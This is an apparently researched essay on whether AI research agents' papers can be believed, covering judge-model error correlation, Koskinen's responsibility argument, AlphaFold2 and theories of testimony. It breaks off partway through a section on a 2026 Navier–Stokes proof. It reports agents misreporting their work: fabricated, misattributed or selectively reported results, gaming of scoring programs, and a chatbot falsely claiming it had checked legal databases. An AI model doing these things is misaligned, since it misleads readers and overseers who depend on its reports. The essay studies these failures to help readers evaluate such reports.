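# How far AI-generated experimental reports can be trusted as testimony

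## What it means to take an AI system's report on its word

AI systems now run experiments and write the papers that report the results. Most readers of such a paper will never repeat the work. If they believe the results, they do so because a source told them, which is also why people believe most of what they know about history, medicine and the news. Philosophers study this kind of belief under the heading of testimony. Their central question, which also applies to machines, is when a reader may believe a report because of its source and when the reader needs some further check.

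A reader who accepts a typical sentence from a machine-learning paper, such as "Method A reached 91% accuracy over five runs," also has to accept at least four other things.

- The runs took place. If no run or measurement produced the 91%, the report is a fabrication.
- The 91% comes from those five runs. A genuine number can land in the wrong sentence: it may belong to method B, to an easier portion of the data, or to an earlier run with different settings. That is misattribution.
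- Nothing is missing. Suppose the system made twenty runs averaging 87% and wrote up the best five without mentioning the other fifteen. Each figure would be real, and the reader would still have the wrong idea of method A. That is selective reporting.
- The test measures what the paper takes it to measure. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, a study of how to catch breaches of research integrity by AI systems, give as examples tuning a method on held-out test data and exploiting flaws in the scoring program. Either can yield a real 91% from five real runs, and the figure would tell nobody how method A does on new data.

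A check for one kind of error can miss the others. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues point out in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) that the obvious automated test, searching the system's files for the reported value, misses most misattributed numbers because those numbers are in the files. Misattribution was the more common error in their sample. They argue that it is better to check which run produced the number.

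### Agents, logs and judge models

A research agent is a language model that plans steps, runs code or instruments and writes up the results with little human direction. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as an agent only if it chooses the next action itself in at least one stage of the research. This excludes a chatbot that a person directs at every step.

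While the agent works, the computer keeps an execution log of what ran and what came out. The language model writes the agent's report separately, and nothing forces the report to match the log. A human scientist's paper relates to the laboratory notebook in much the same way. But a reader can question a human analyst about a report, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, while people who read an agent's report often never see the code or the logs. Publishing the code alone does not solve this, because it gives readers no record of what the agent actually ran. Among 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run.

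A judge model is a language model that grades or audits another model's work. It might receive a paper, the agent's files and a list of questions, and return a verdict on whether each number traces to a result. Logs are long and referees are busy, so much of what researchers know about the honesty of agents' papers comes from judge models, whose verdicts are also AI reports. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a judge from a different vendor, run through different software, the new judge passed twice as many as the original.

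### Testimony, reliance, trust and defeaters

Testimony here means a statement offered to others as true, which they may believe because the source said it. Leonard (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, contrasts C. A. J. Coady's stricter definition with Jennifer Lackey's looser one. Coady requires the speaker to have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. For Lackey, a speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey information, but an act of communication can also count as testimony for a hearer, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take it as conveying information. An agent's paper fits this second sense fairly well, even if, as *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues, present language models cannot make assertions at all.

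Relying on a source or device means acting or believing something because you expect it to work, with no thought of holding it answerable. Trust is reliance on someone you can hold answerable for letting you down. In the standard example, which McLeod uses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, someone whose alarm clock breaks may feel disappointed but has no reason to feel betrayed. By these definitions, a reader might trust the laboratory that puts its name to an agent's paper while only relying on the agent.

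McLeod adds that, past some threshold, the more one person monitors another, the less they trust that person. Similarly, a reader who has traced every number in a report to its log entry no longer takes the report on its word for those numbers, but uses it as an index to the evidence.

A defeater is information that removes or weakens a reader's justification for believing a report. Goldman (2001) gives an example in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities. You sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some justification for believing the descriptions. When you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, that discovery is a defeater.

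Leonard's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* separate psychological defeaters, which are doubts the hearer actually has, from normative defeaters, which are doubts the hearer ought to have given the evidence. Normative defeaters matter more for AI reports, because fluent prose does little by itself to raise doubts. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, recalls a lawyer who in 2023 asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. Anyone who knew about this limitation and still believed the reply had a normative defeater, however confident they felt.

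### What the two standard views ask of a reader

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the source reliable, that these reasons must not themselves rest on more testimony, and that there must be no undefeated defeaters, or unanswered reasons for doubt. The view goes back to David Hume and is mainly motivated by the fear of gullibility. Without such a requirement, a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger just because the reader had no reason to doubt the claim. Non-reductionists, who trace their view to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe by default unless a defeater appears. In Tyler Burge's version, which Goldman discusses, a person may accept whatever is intelligible and presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to.

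Reductionism has a global and a local form. The global form requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Elizabeth Fricker objected that testimony is too varied a category for this, since people are reliable about their taste in music and much less so about politics. Her objection is stronger for AI reports, because a language model's good record on textbook chemistry gives little reason to believe its account of what it did on a computing cluster.

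The local form requires reasons to believe this source on this kind of matter. For an agent, that would mean a track record of earlier reports that somebody compared with the logs and found to match. Such a record is hard to establish. Magnus observes that a chatbot's error rate varies with the topic and the wording of the prompt, and that developers change the system between one conversation and the next. The checking can also become circular, as Leonard describes for human witnesses, if I check Alice's word against Bill's, Bill's against Carly's, and Carly's against Alice's. A reader who believes an agent because a judge model rated it reliable, and trusts the judge model because its developer vouched for it, is still relying only on testimony.

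Critics of local reductionism cite the traveller who asks a stranger for directions. They argue that the traveller is entitled to believe the answer despite knowing nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can draw on the context. That seems right, since most adults know their own streets and gain nothing by misdirecting visitors, and the traveller knows this from long experience of people. Nobody has comparable experience of a research agent released last month, so the example gives less support for believing its reports without having reasons to trust them.

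Non-reductionism seems more generous, but how far it extends to machines depends on the basis for its default trust in testimony. Reid grounded that trust in human nature, arguing that people are disposed to tell the truth and to believe others, and have some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. His argument gives no direct support to believing a language model. Burge's principle might, since it does not mention human nature. Even then, some non-reductionists require hearers to watch for defeaters, and a reader who looks will find published evidence that agents' papers often misstate the work behind them. That evidence weakens the default trust, and to restore it the reader needs some fact about this agent or this report, which is much the same thing the reductionist asks for.

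The views give different answers about an agent with no track record, good or bad. Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook, apparently written in English, with an entry about hungry tigers eating their friends. The finder has no reason either to believe or to doubt the entry. Critics of non-reductionism say that believing it would be irrational, which is hard to reject. The first paper from an agent of unfamiliar design is a milder case, because people know something about how such systems work. Goldman leaves the dispute open, but argues that whatever the default, what a hearer learns about a speaker can make a massive difference to whether the hearer is justified.

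### How far a report should move belief

Bayes' rule puts a size on that difference. In odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

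The figures in this example are hypothetical. A reader gives the claim about method A a 30% chance of being true. The agent reports success 95% of the time when such a result is true and 60% of the time when it is false. A check then passes 90% of true results and 10% of false ones.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new item | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.43 | 0.30 |
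| The agent reports success | 0.95/0.60 = 1.58 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| A check passes | 0.90/0.10 = 9 | 6.1 | 0.86 |
| A second, independent check passes | 9 | 55 | 0.98 |
| Or: a second check that repeats the first one's errors passes | 1 | 6.1 | 0.86 |

The agent's word is weak evidence here because the agent claims success in 60% of the cases where there was none. If that rate were 5%, its word alone would raise the reader's belief to 0.89. Reporting every true success, instead of 95% of them, would raise it only to 0.42. To judge a report, a reader therefore needs to know how often the agent claims success when there was none.

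In the example, a failed check would cut belief from 0.40 to about 0.07, because this check rarely fails a true result. Many real checks are more cautious. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers to an agent's files and certifies only the clear cases. It certified about a quarter of the claims they tested, but human annotators judged most of the others traceable as well, so failing a check like this is weak evidence against a claim.

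### When a second check adds something

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the second check makes its own mistakes. Goldman worked out the general case. Let X be the first source's endorsement of a claim H and Y the second's. The likelihood ratio for the two together is

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)

The second fraction measures how much evidence Y adds. Suppose Y is a guru's disciple who believes whatever the guru, X, believes. If X believes H, Y is certain to believe it too, whether or not H is true, so the fraction is 1. The fraction is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. That can happen if Y reached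 the belief independently, such as through a separate experiment, or if Y examined X's reasons critically and might have rejected them.

David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this, that a non-independent opinion adds nothing, is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might carry some information, since a disciple's careful choice of guru is some evidence about the guru. The arithmetic still holds wherever the second fraction equals 1, and people can measure whether it does for automated checks.

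A check of a report is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the report's errors. When a reader combines several checks, their errors must not share a cause with one another either. Replaying an agent's saved results is a good way to catch a miscopied number, but *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which presents a tool for testing research claims, cautions that a replay checks a recorded computation and is not a new experiment. If test data leaked into the training of method A, the replay will return 91% again without revealing the leak. Rerunning the code itself can reveal more. In that study, it showed that the paper on a method called MMD-FUSE stated a setting that its released code does not use.

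Researchers have measured independence most directly in judge models, where it is also easiest to assume. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, pick the better of two answers where the right choice was known. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which here is about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse case, in which nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

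Better judges still tended to make the same errors. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If that correlation held in the worked example, for true and false results alike, the second check would pass about 60% of the false results that the first had wrongly passed, compared with 10% if the checks were independent. The second check's likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to about 1.6, the same as for the agent's own word, and it would raise belief from 0.86 to 0.91 instead of 0.98. Picking the better answer is a different task from auditing an experiment, so the correlation for audits could be higher or lower.

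Choosing a judge from another company is the usual precaution against shared errors, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more shared error among models from the same developer, which supports the precaution, but also among more accurate models, which limits how much it can help. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with one another (0.42 against 0.40). In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Two Qwen judges of different sizes had less overlap in their errors.

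Mixing strong judges with weaker ones did reduce shared error. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading judges alone and 93.3% for a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small judges made errors of their own and were right only about two times in three.

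## AlphaFold2 and the dispute over relying on a system nobody can answer for

Error rates and likelihood ratios describe how often an AI system is right or wrong. Many philosophers of science think that scientists also need colleagues who can answer for their work. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI systems cannot meet this need, because they cannot answer for anything and nobody else can fully answer for them. Social epistemology is the study of how people get knowledge from and with each other.

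Koskinen had image classifiers and simulations in mind, and the main counterexample to her argument is the protein-structure program AlphaFold2. Unlike research agents, none of these systems writes papers, so we need a further argument to say which side of the dispute helps a reader of the agents' reports.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen starts from the division of labour in research. A geneticist, a statistician and a programmer may write a paper together even though none of them could redo the others' parts. John Hardwig, who started the current discussion of this dependence in 1985, concluded that much of our knowledge ultimately rests on the trustworthiness of the people involved. Koskinen calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague opaque when the scientist lacks the expertise to check the colleague's work at all.

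Koskinen then argues that opaque dependence requires trust as well as reliance. Collaborators count on each other not to fake data, cut corners or steal ideas, and they also count on each other's value judgements. Torsten Wilholt points out that researchers trade some risks against others throughout a project. For example, a toxicologist has to decide how much evidence of harm is enough to call a chemical dangerous, and co-authors have to be able to accept that decision. Peer review and training constrain both conduct and judgement, but somebody has to trust the reviewers too. Koskinen calls this position the necessary trust view and finds it convincing.

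Ordinary instruments are no problem for this view. Most people who use an electron microscope could not explain in detail how it works, but somebody can, and that person can take responsibility for it. A scientist who uses an instrument without understanding it is depending on other scientists, just as people who cross a bridge depend on its engineers.

The trouble comes from a kind of opacity that Paul Humphreys described in 2009. A process is opaque to you if you don't know everything relevant about it, which you can fix by learning more. It is *essentially* opaque to you if, given your nature, you could never know everything that bears on whether its results are justified. Humphreys thought scientific simulations were already too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Koskinen argues that many machine-learning systems are essentially opaque even to their developers, so nobody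 can do for them what the engineer does for the bridge.

Her example is a sticker designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, a small, colourful printed patch that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. It is not entirely clear why the attack works so well, though biased data was not the cause. Nobody could have answered for the weakness until somebody found it.

Koskinen concludes that the best available account of why scientists may depend on each other does not explain why they may depend on an opaque machine. She does not say that AI-based science gets false results or that scientists should give up these systems, which she calls highly useful.

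One reply is that scientists can test the machine. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that if people can't establish a simulation's reliability by inspecting it, they have to use procedures outside it. They list verification and validation, tests of whether results survive changes in the assumptions, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes well what scientists do, but objects that Durán and Formanek don't distinguish trust from reliance and leave out responsibility altogether. Most of the later dispute is about whether a good enough record can make up for the lack of anyone responsible.

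Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as a single agent, with the human answering for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if the human can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen says a scientist will notice when a classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that looks less silly. Andy Clark drops this requirement because nobody monitors the workings of their own memory. Koskinen answers that science does not rely on unexamined memory either. Historians question recollections, and a scientific claim needs a justification that other people can examine, however someone thought of it.

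This last point allows one use of opaque systems. Following Eamon Duede, Koskinen accepts that a scientist may get a hypothesis from an AI system and then justify it by other means.

### Can developers answer for a system they do not fully understand?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that someone can take full responsibility for a system that nobody fully understands. He distinguishes complete knowledge of what happens inside the system from the ability to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He thinks developers can have this ability and that the necessary trust view requires nothing stronger for taking responsibility.

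Peters gives two examples against the stronger requirement, that taking responsibility for something requires fully understanding it. The first is that parents often have no idea why their three-year-old did something, and the child's brain is more complex than any existing AI system, but the parents are still responsible for any damage the child causes. The second is scientists themselves, who Koskinen grants are not fully aware of their own thinking or background assumptions. Peters argues that if full understanding were necessary, no researcher could take responsibility even for their own conclusions, which seems absurd. He adds that the requirement would let AI companies use a product's opacity as an excuse to disclaim responsibility for it.

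Koskinen replied in 2024, and Peters quotes her answers in a second commentary. She addresses the excuse for companies by separating moral and legal responsibility from what she calls informed epistemic responsibility. Developers can be to blame for building a tool whose results they cannot vouch for. She addresses the comparison with human minds by saying that she does not require a full account of anyone's thinking. A researcher who sorts data into categories must be able to explain, on request, the basis of the categories and the criteria for individual cases. Someone who uses an opaque classifier on a large data set cannot do this, so colleagues have no guarantee that the choices made in sorting the data are acceptable.

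In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters answers that human classifiers give no guarantee either. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her accuracy on earlier scans. Those are good reasons, but irrelevant features of the scan may have swayed her without her knowing. Explanation tools for AI can offer similar reasons. Some highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classification, and developers can check the highlighting by masking those parts and seeing whether the system's performance drops.

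He also argues that some uncertainty is normal in empirical science, which always draws conclusions from incomplete evidence. Nobody thinks this stops scientists from taking responsibility for their conclusions. He suggests treating trust as a matter of degree, so that AI-based research could deserve somewhat less trust than purely human research and still deserve enough. The developers would have to make their models accurate, have the relevant experts verify and validate them, involve scientists in designing and updating them, and keep monitoring and controlling them. The explanations would also have to be understandable, plausible and sufficiently faithful to what the model did.

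Peters seems right that full understanding is too much to ask, but it is less clear that he has dealt with Koskinen's more modest demand. When a radiologist states her criteria, a colleague can apply them to the same scans and see whether the diagnoses agree. It then matters less whether those criteria actually led her to her diagnoses. A heat map highlighting part of an image is useful in the same way only if someone can turn it into a rule and test the rule. Peters himself says that current explanation methods may be far from meeting his conditions.

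Peters's argument from normal uncertainty works best where someone has measured how often the system is wrong. Doctors who know that a medical test misses one case in ten can allow for its errors. Users of a system with an unknown error rate are much worse off, however fallible the rest of science is.

### What AlphaFold2's users can rely on

One such case is AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Experiments have established a few hundred thousand protein structures, often after long laboratory work, while AI has predicted more than 200 million.

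The main public test of such programs is a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which takes place every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out, or are about to, but have not yet published. Contestants see only the amino-acid sequences and submit predicted structures, which assessors compare with the experimental ones. Because the experimental structures are unpublished when the predictions are made, contestants cannot adjust their programs to fit them, and they cannot have been in the training data.

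Assessors score the match using GDT_TS. They lay the prediction over the experimental structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. A prediction that places 75% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 97% within 4 and 100% within 8 scores 90.5. Researchers at the contest regarded a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. AlphaFold2 was the first program to reach it, as the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of the larger claims made for AI, acknowledges.

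AlphaFold2 supplies confidence scores to help a biologist decide whether to believe its prediction for a particular protein, which a good average cannot show. One of them, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each amino acid and estimates how accurate the predicted structure is immediately around it. A score above 90 is usually read as very high confidence, and one below 50 as a sign that the user should not rely on that part, which may have no fixed shape. A separate score estimates the error in the position of one part of the protein relative to another. A user needs both scores because AlphaFold2 may predict two halves of a protein well but assign low confidence to how they fit together.

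AlphaFold2's confidence scores are its estimates of its own accuracy, so they are similar to a self-report. Biologists are entitled to use them because researchers have compared the scores with experimental structures and found that higher scores go with smaller errors. However, a confident prediction of one shape does not rule out that the protein takes another when it binds to something.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, takes AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists who depend on an opaque system need it to be reliable, but don't need to trust it or trust anyone to understand everything it learned in training. In his view, there must be compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the context in question, and trustworthy researchers must have carried out the evaluation properly.

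Ortmann's account still involves trust, but in someone who can answer for the test rather than, as Koskinen wants, someone who can answer for the workings of the system. This seems reasonable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a patient did better to ask whether it had helped other patients than to look for someone who understood the chemistry. Koskinen could object that the chemistry of aspirin was always discoverable, whereas nobody will ever follow AlphaFold2's computations in full. But the prospect of a later explanation does not seem to have made aspirin safer to take beforehand.

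Her point about value judgements is harder to set aside, though it has little force in the case of AlphaFold2. The position of an atom depends little on anybody's values, and contestants and assessors agree on what counts as an error. That is much less true of a system that sorts patients into risk groups or labels social media posts as hateful. Someone has to choose those categories, and a high score on a test set shows only that the system's output matches the labels people gave the test examples.

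*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) holds that three claims about AlphaFold cannot all be true: that it produces scientific knowledge, that predictions alone count as scientific knowledge only if someone could derive them from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. It defends the first two and rejects the third. In a parallel dispute, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust AI systems that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, and Fan denies it. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows, though that paper uses "trust" more broadly than this report does. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* takes the opposite side for medicine, out of concern that opaque systems, even usually accurate ones, undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high.

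Biologists seem cautious. The Genuine Intelligence Project cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists said they usually or always trust AlphaFold's results, and it reports that researchers are publishing more experimental structures than before. The survey figure is second-hand and may partly reflect how people understood the word "trust", but it suggests that many users treat a prediction as a strong hypothesis and test it when it matters.

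### Whether this carries over to research agents

Ortmann's argument depends on a test for the context in question, and for AlphaFold2 that context is fairly stable. The program always predicts the same kind of thing, a protein's structure. An experiment can show whether the prediction is right, and error is measured the same way for every protein. A released version also doesn't change after people test it.

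A research agent's paper differs in nearly all these respects. It may claim that a method reached 91% accuracy, that this beats earlier methods, that one component explains the improvement, and that the approach should work on other problems. An error in the first claim has little in common with an error in the last. No contest can test an agent against withheld answers to every question it might take up, because nobody has the answers to many of them yet. Developers also keep changing the system, as Magnus observes of chatbots.

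*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that the methods that make generative models reliable in science draw on established knowledge of the thing under study, and that where scientists lack such knowledge, it may be impossible to build a reliable procedure around the model. CASP can test AlphaFold2's predictions because laboratories can determine protein structures without it. An agent is most useful where there are no independently established answers, but its users then have the least to check it against.

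An agent's freedom to choose its experiments also causes a problem, because the reliability of its reported successes depends on which ideas it tests. Suppose careful measurement shows that its experiments detect 90% of true ideas and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. If the agent tests 1,000 ideas, half of them true, it will report about 450 true successes and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its reported successes will be true. If it then tests another 1,000 more adventurous ideas, of which only 5% are true, it will report about 45 true successes and 48 false ones. About half of these reported successes will be false, even though the experiments are as good as before.

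AlphaFold2's users pick the proteins and can see whether they resemble those it was tested on. A reader of an agent's paper usually sees only the idea that worked. To judge the paper by the agent's track record, the reader would also have to know how the agent chose its ideas and how many it tried. A track record on textbook problems or well-known benchmarks does not include this information.

AlphaFold2's confidence scores have no close counterpart in an agent's prose either. An agent can write that the evidence is strong or that a result is preliminary. Readers could use such phrases as confidence scores if someone had checked many of the claims they accompany and found that "strong" claims held up more often. Without that check, the phrases are evidence only of how the agent writes.

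All this counts against believing an agent's whole paper because of the agent's record, but a record may still justify believing some of the paper's claims. The claim that a number came from a particular run is narrow and has a definite answer. People can check hundreds of such claims against the files and count the errors, much as CASP's assessors do with protein predictions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample of reported numbers is a start. If an agent had a good record on such claims, with the same model and the same kind of task, Ortmann's argument would support relying on it for the next one, but not relying on its explanation of why the method works.

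An agent's experimental results are in one way easier to justify than AlphaFold2's predictions. AlphaFold2's predictions come directly from a computation that nobody can follow. An agent's decision to run an experiment also comes from such a computation, but the experiment itself is ordinary code, which a programmer can read and run again. If readers had the code and logs, an agent's paper could therefore meet Koskinen's demand for a public justification, regardless of how the agent came up with the idea. Someone who had examined the code and logs could also answer for the result in roughly the informed sense Koskinen has in mind. Koskinen's original objection still applies in full to results that rest on the opaque model's own judgement, such as when the agent reads a thousand interview answers and sorts them into categories.

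The remaining open-ended claims are best treated as hypotheses that need support from elsewhere, which is how Duede treats AI-generated ideas. Peters thinks this is slightly too strict. Scientists sometimes give a speculation a little evidential weight if it links findings that nobody had connected before. An agent's proposed explanation could make such a link, and its origin would not count against it. The weight would come from the linked findings, which the reader would have to know from another source.

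### Does testimony need someone who vouches for it?

So far the question has been when a reader may rely on a system. An agent's paper also reads like somebody telling the reader something, and philosophers disagree about whether it is testimony. The answer affects what a reader should look for before believing it.

According to the assurance view, which Richard Moran and others defend, a speaker who tells you something gives you their word as well as evidence. They take responsibility for its truth and entitle you to complain if it is false. A photograph or footprint can also give you a reason to believe something, but without anyone giving you their word. Elizabeth Fricker similarly holds that speakers are responsible for the truth of what they tell others. Sanford Goldberg says that testimony has to come from someone others can assess as rational and responsible. If a computer gives false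 information, he says, people blame the programmer or how they used it rather than the computer.

On this view, the agent's statement that method A reached 91% is not testimony, because the agent cannot give its word. A reader who wants testimony has to find a person or organisation that stands behind the figure, and should look for one that could know whether it is right. A scientist who signs an agent's paper without looking at the logs accepts the blame for errors, which may be worth something, but knows no better than the reader whether there are any.

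Jennifer Lackey rejects the idea that hearers learn by taking over what a speaker believes. In her best-known case, a creationist teacher called Stella thinks evolutionary theory is false but also thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She consults good sources and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils come to know this, though Stella neither believes nor knows it. In a stranger case, an injury and an operation leave Bertha with two faults that cancel out. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, but she lies and says it was a deer. Her beliefs are wrong and she is insincere, but what she says is reliably true, and Lackey thinks other people can learn from it.

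Lackey concludes that what matters is the reliability of the statement, not the state of mind behind it. She also requires the hearer to have some positive reason for believing the speaker. She argues against the assurance view with the example of an eavesdropper, who has received no assurance but seems to have just as good a reason to believe a reliable speaker as the person being addressed. If so, assurance changes the relationship between speaker and hearer without adding to the evidence. A defender of assurance can fairly reply that the eavesdropper lacks the right to hold the speaker to account, but a reader who mainly wants to know whether method A works may not need that right.

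Her cases seem to allow for testimony from machines, since Bertha shows that statements can be worth believing without sincerity or true belief behind them. But Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes Lackey as holding that "testimonial beliefs are acquired from persons", who have intentions, desires and motives. That restriction can determine whether we call an agent's statement testimony, but a reader can still apply her test of reliability to it. For the 91% figure, the test is whether statements of this kind, from this agent, under these conditions, usually turn out true. Stella's case also shows how much work the test involves. Her pupils learn from her because she consults good sources and passes on what they say. If she sometimes misremembered the sources and filled the gaps with plausible sentences, neither her sincerity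 nor the quality of the sources would help her pupils.

### Other ways to classify an AI's statement

One alternative is to treat the statement as an instrument reading. Fricker does this with recorded announcements at railway stations. She calls them fake testimony but accepts that a traveller can still believe the train times after learning that no one is speaking. Believing an instrument requires that someone has compared its readings with known values, that the user is measuring something within the tested range, and that the instrument is in working order. AlphaFold2 fits this model well. An agent's paper fits it only for the kinds of claim that somebody has checked in bulk, and the agent, unlike a thermometer, chooses which results to report. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning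 are new to philosophy, so the comparison may be limited even for systems that only predict.

Freiman proposes a new category, AI-testimony. He thinks the usual theories exclude machines because they assume that whoever testifies has intentions, is open to praise and blame, and can be an object of trust. He accepts that machines meet none of these conditions and changes the concept to suit. A person gets knowledge by AI-testimony if

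- the system's output states a proposition or lets the person infer one;
- an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
- the output comes across to the person much as a human's testimony would;
- the proposition is true.

The second condition rules out a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction. It also rules out a phone that reads out a text message from your brother, since your brother is the one testifying. A paper that an AI agent wrote on its own would qualify, but it would be harder to say whether the paper still qualified if a scientist rewrote half of it.

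Freiman's category describes what happens when people read such a paper, but it offers little help in deciding whether to believe it. A lucky guess in fluent English could satisfy all four conditions of his definition as worded. Similarity to human speech depends on how the output seems to the reader, and a false report can seem just as human. Freiman places responsibility with the people and institutions behind the system, but he admits that it is hard to divide among so many and leaves the details to future work. A reader who accepts his category still needs evidence that the agent is reliable and needs to find out which of those people would answer for a false result.

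*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, proposes modelling AI systems as testifiers. Bell starts from the idea that AI systems can function much like experts and advisers, so questions about people have counterparts for machines. Just as a layperson has to choose between rival experts, a user has to choose between "pseudoexperts". Scientists often model a thing as something it is not, as when physicists treat a surface as frictionless, and this does no harm as long as friction would not change the answer. A reader who models an AI agent as a witness should likewise ask whether the differences between the two would change the answer. The rule that a source's past accuracy matters is probably safe to borrow, but it is less safe to assume that a source who gives a detailed, first-hand account was there, because a language model can produce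 the details without the experiment.

Magnus doubts that people's existing ways of judging sources work for chatbots. Trusting a human source, he says, presupposes that the person knows the matter and is sincere, and both require beliefs, which chatbots do not have in the usual sense. He also denies that a chatbot can have authority, because it has a model of what people say but no independent connection to the things they talk about. He suggests that a language model trained on every recorded chess game and all the conversation about chess might play decently and then make an illegal move, or answer with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Researchers have trained a model on games of Othello alone and found that it represents the state of the board, but Magnus replies that a general chatbot's moves would also depend on everything else it has read, including Shakespeare's *Othello*. He does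 not object to trusting machines in general, since he believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. For a chatbot's claim he recommends caution, which in practice means looking for confirmation elsewhere.

Unlike the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 that Magnus was writing about, a research agent runs code and reads the output. This matters to his argument because it connects the agent to something besides other people's words. When method A scores 91%, the number appears in the agent's context because the code produced it. But that number is only one of many influences on the report the agent then writes, so a reader still has to compare the report with the log.

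## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 and what a proof checker settles

A reader can check a mathematical proof without a log. If every step follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, whoever wrote the proof and however they arrived at it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The company published a 166-page paper that even specialists find hard to read, and a version of the proof that a computer can check step by step.

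### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force, so the equation is Newton's second law for fluids. The second equation means the fluid does not compress or expand.

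For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations must stay smooth forever. The alternative is a "blowup", in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing a real fluid at a blowup.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to this and six other problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. The official description lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Statement A is that with no outside force, every smooth initial flow stays smooth forever. Statement C is that for some smooth initial flow and some smooth outside force, no solution stays smooth forever. B and D are the versions of A and C for flows that repeat in space. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D.

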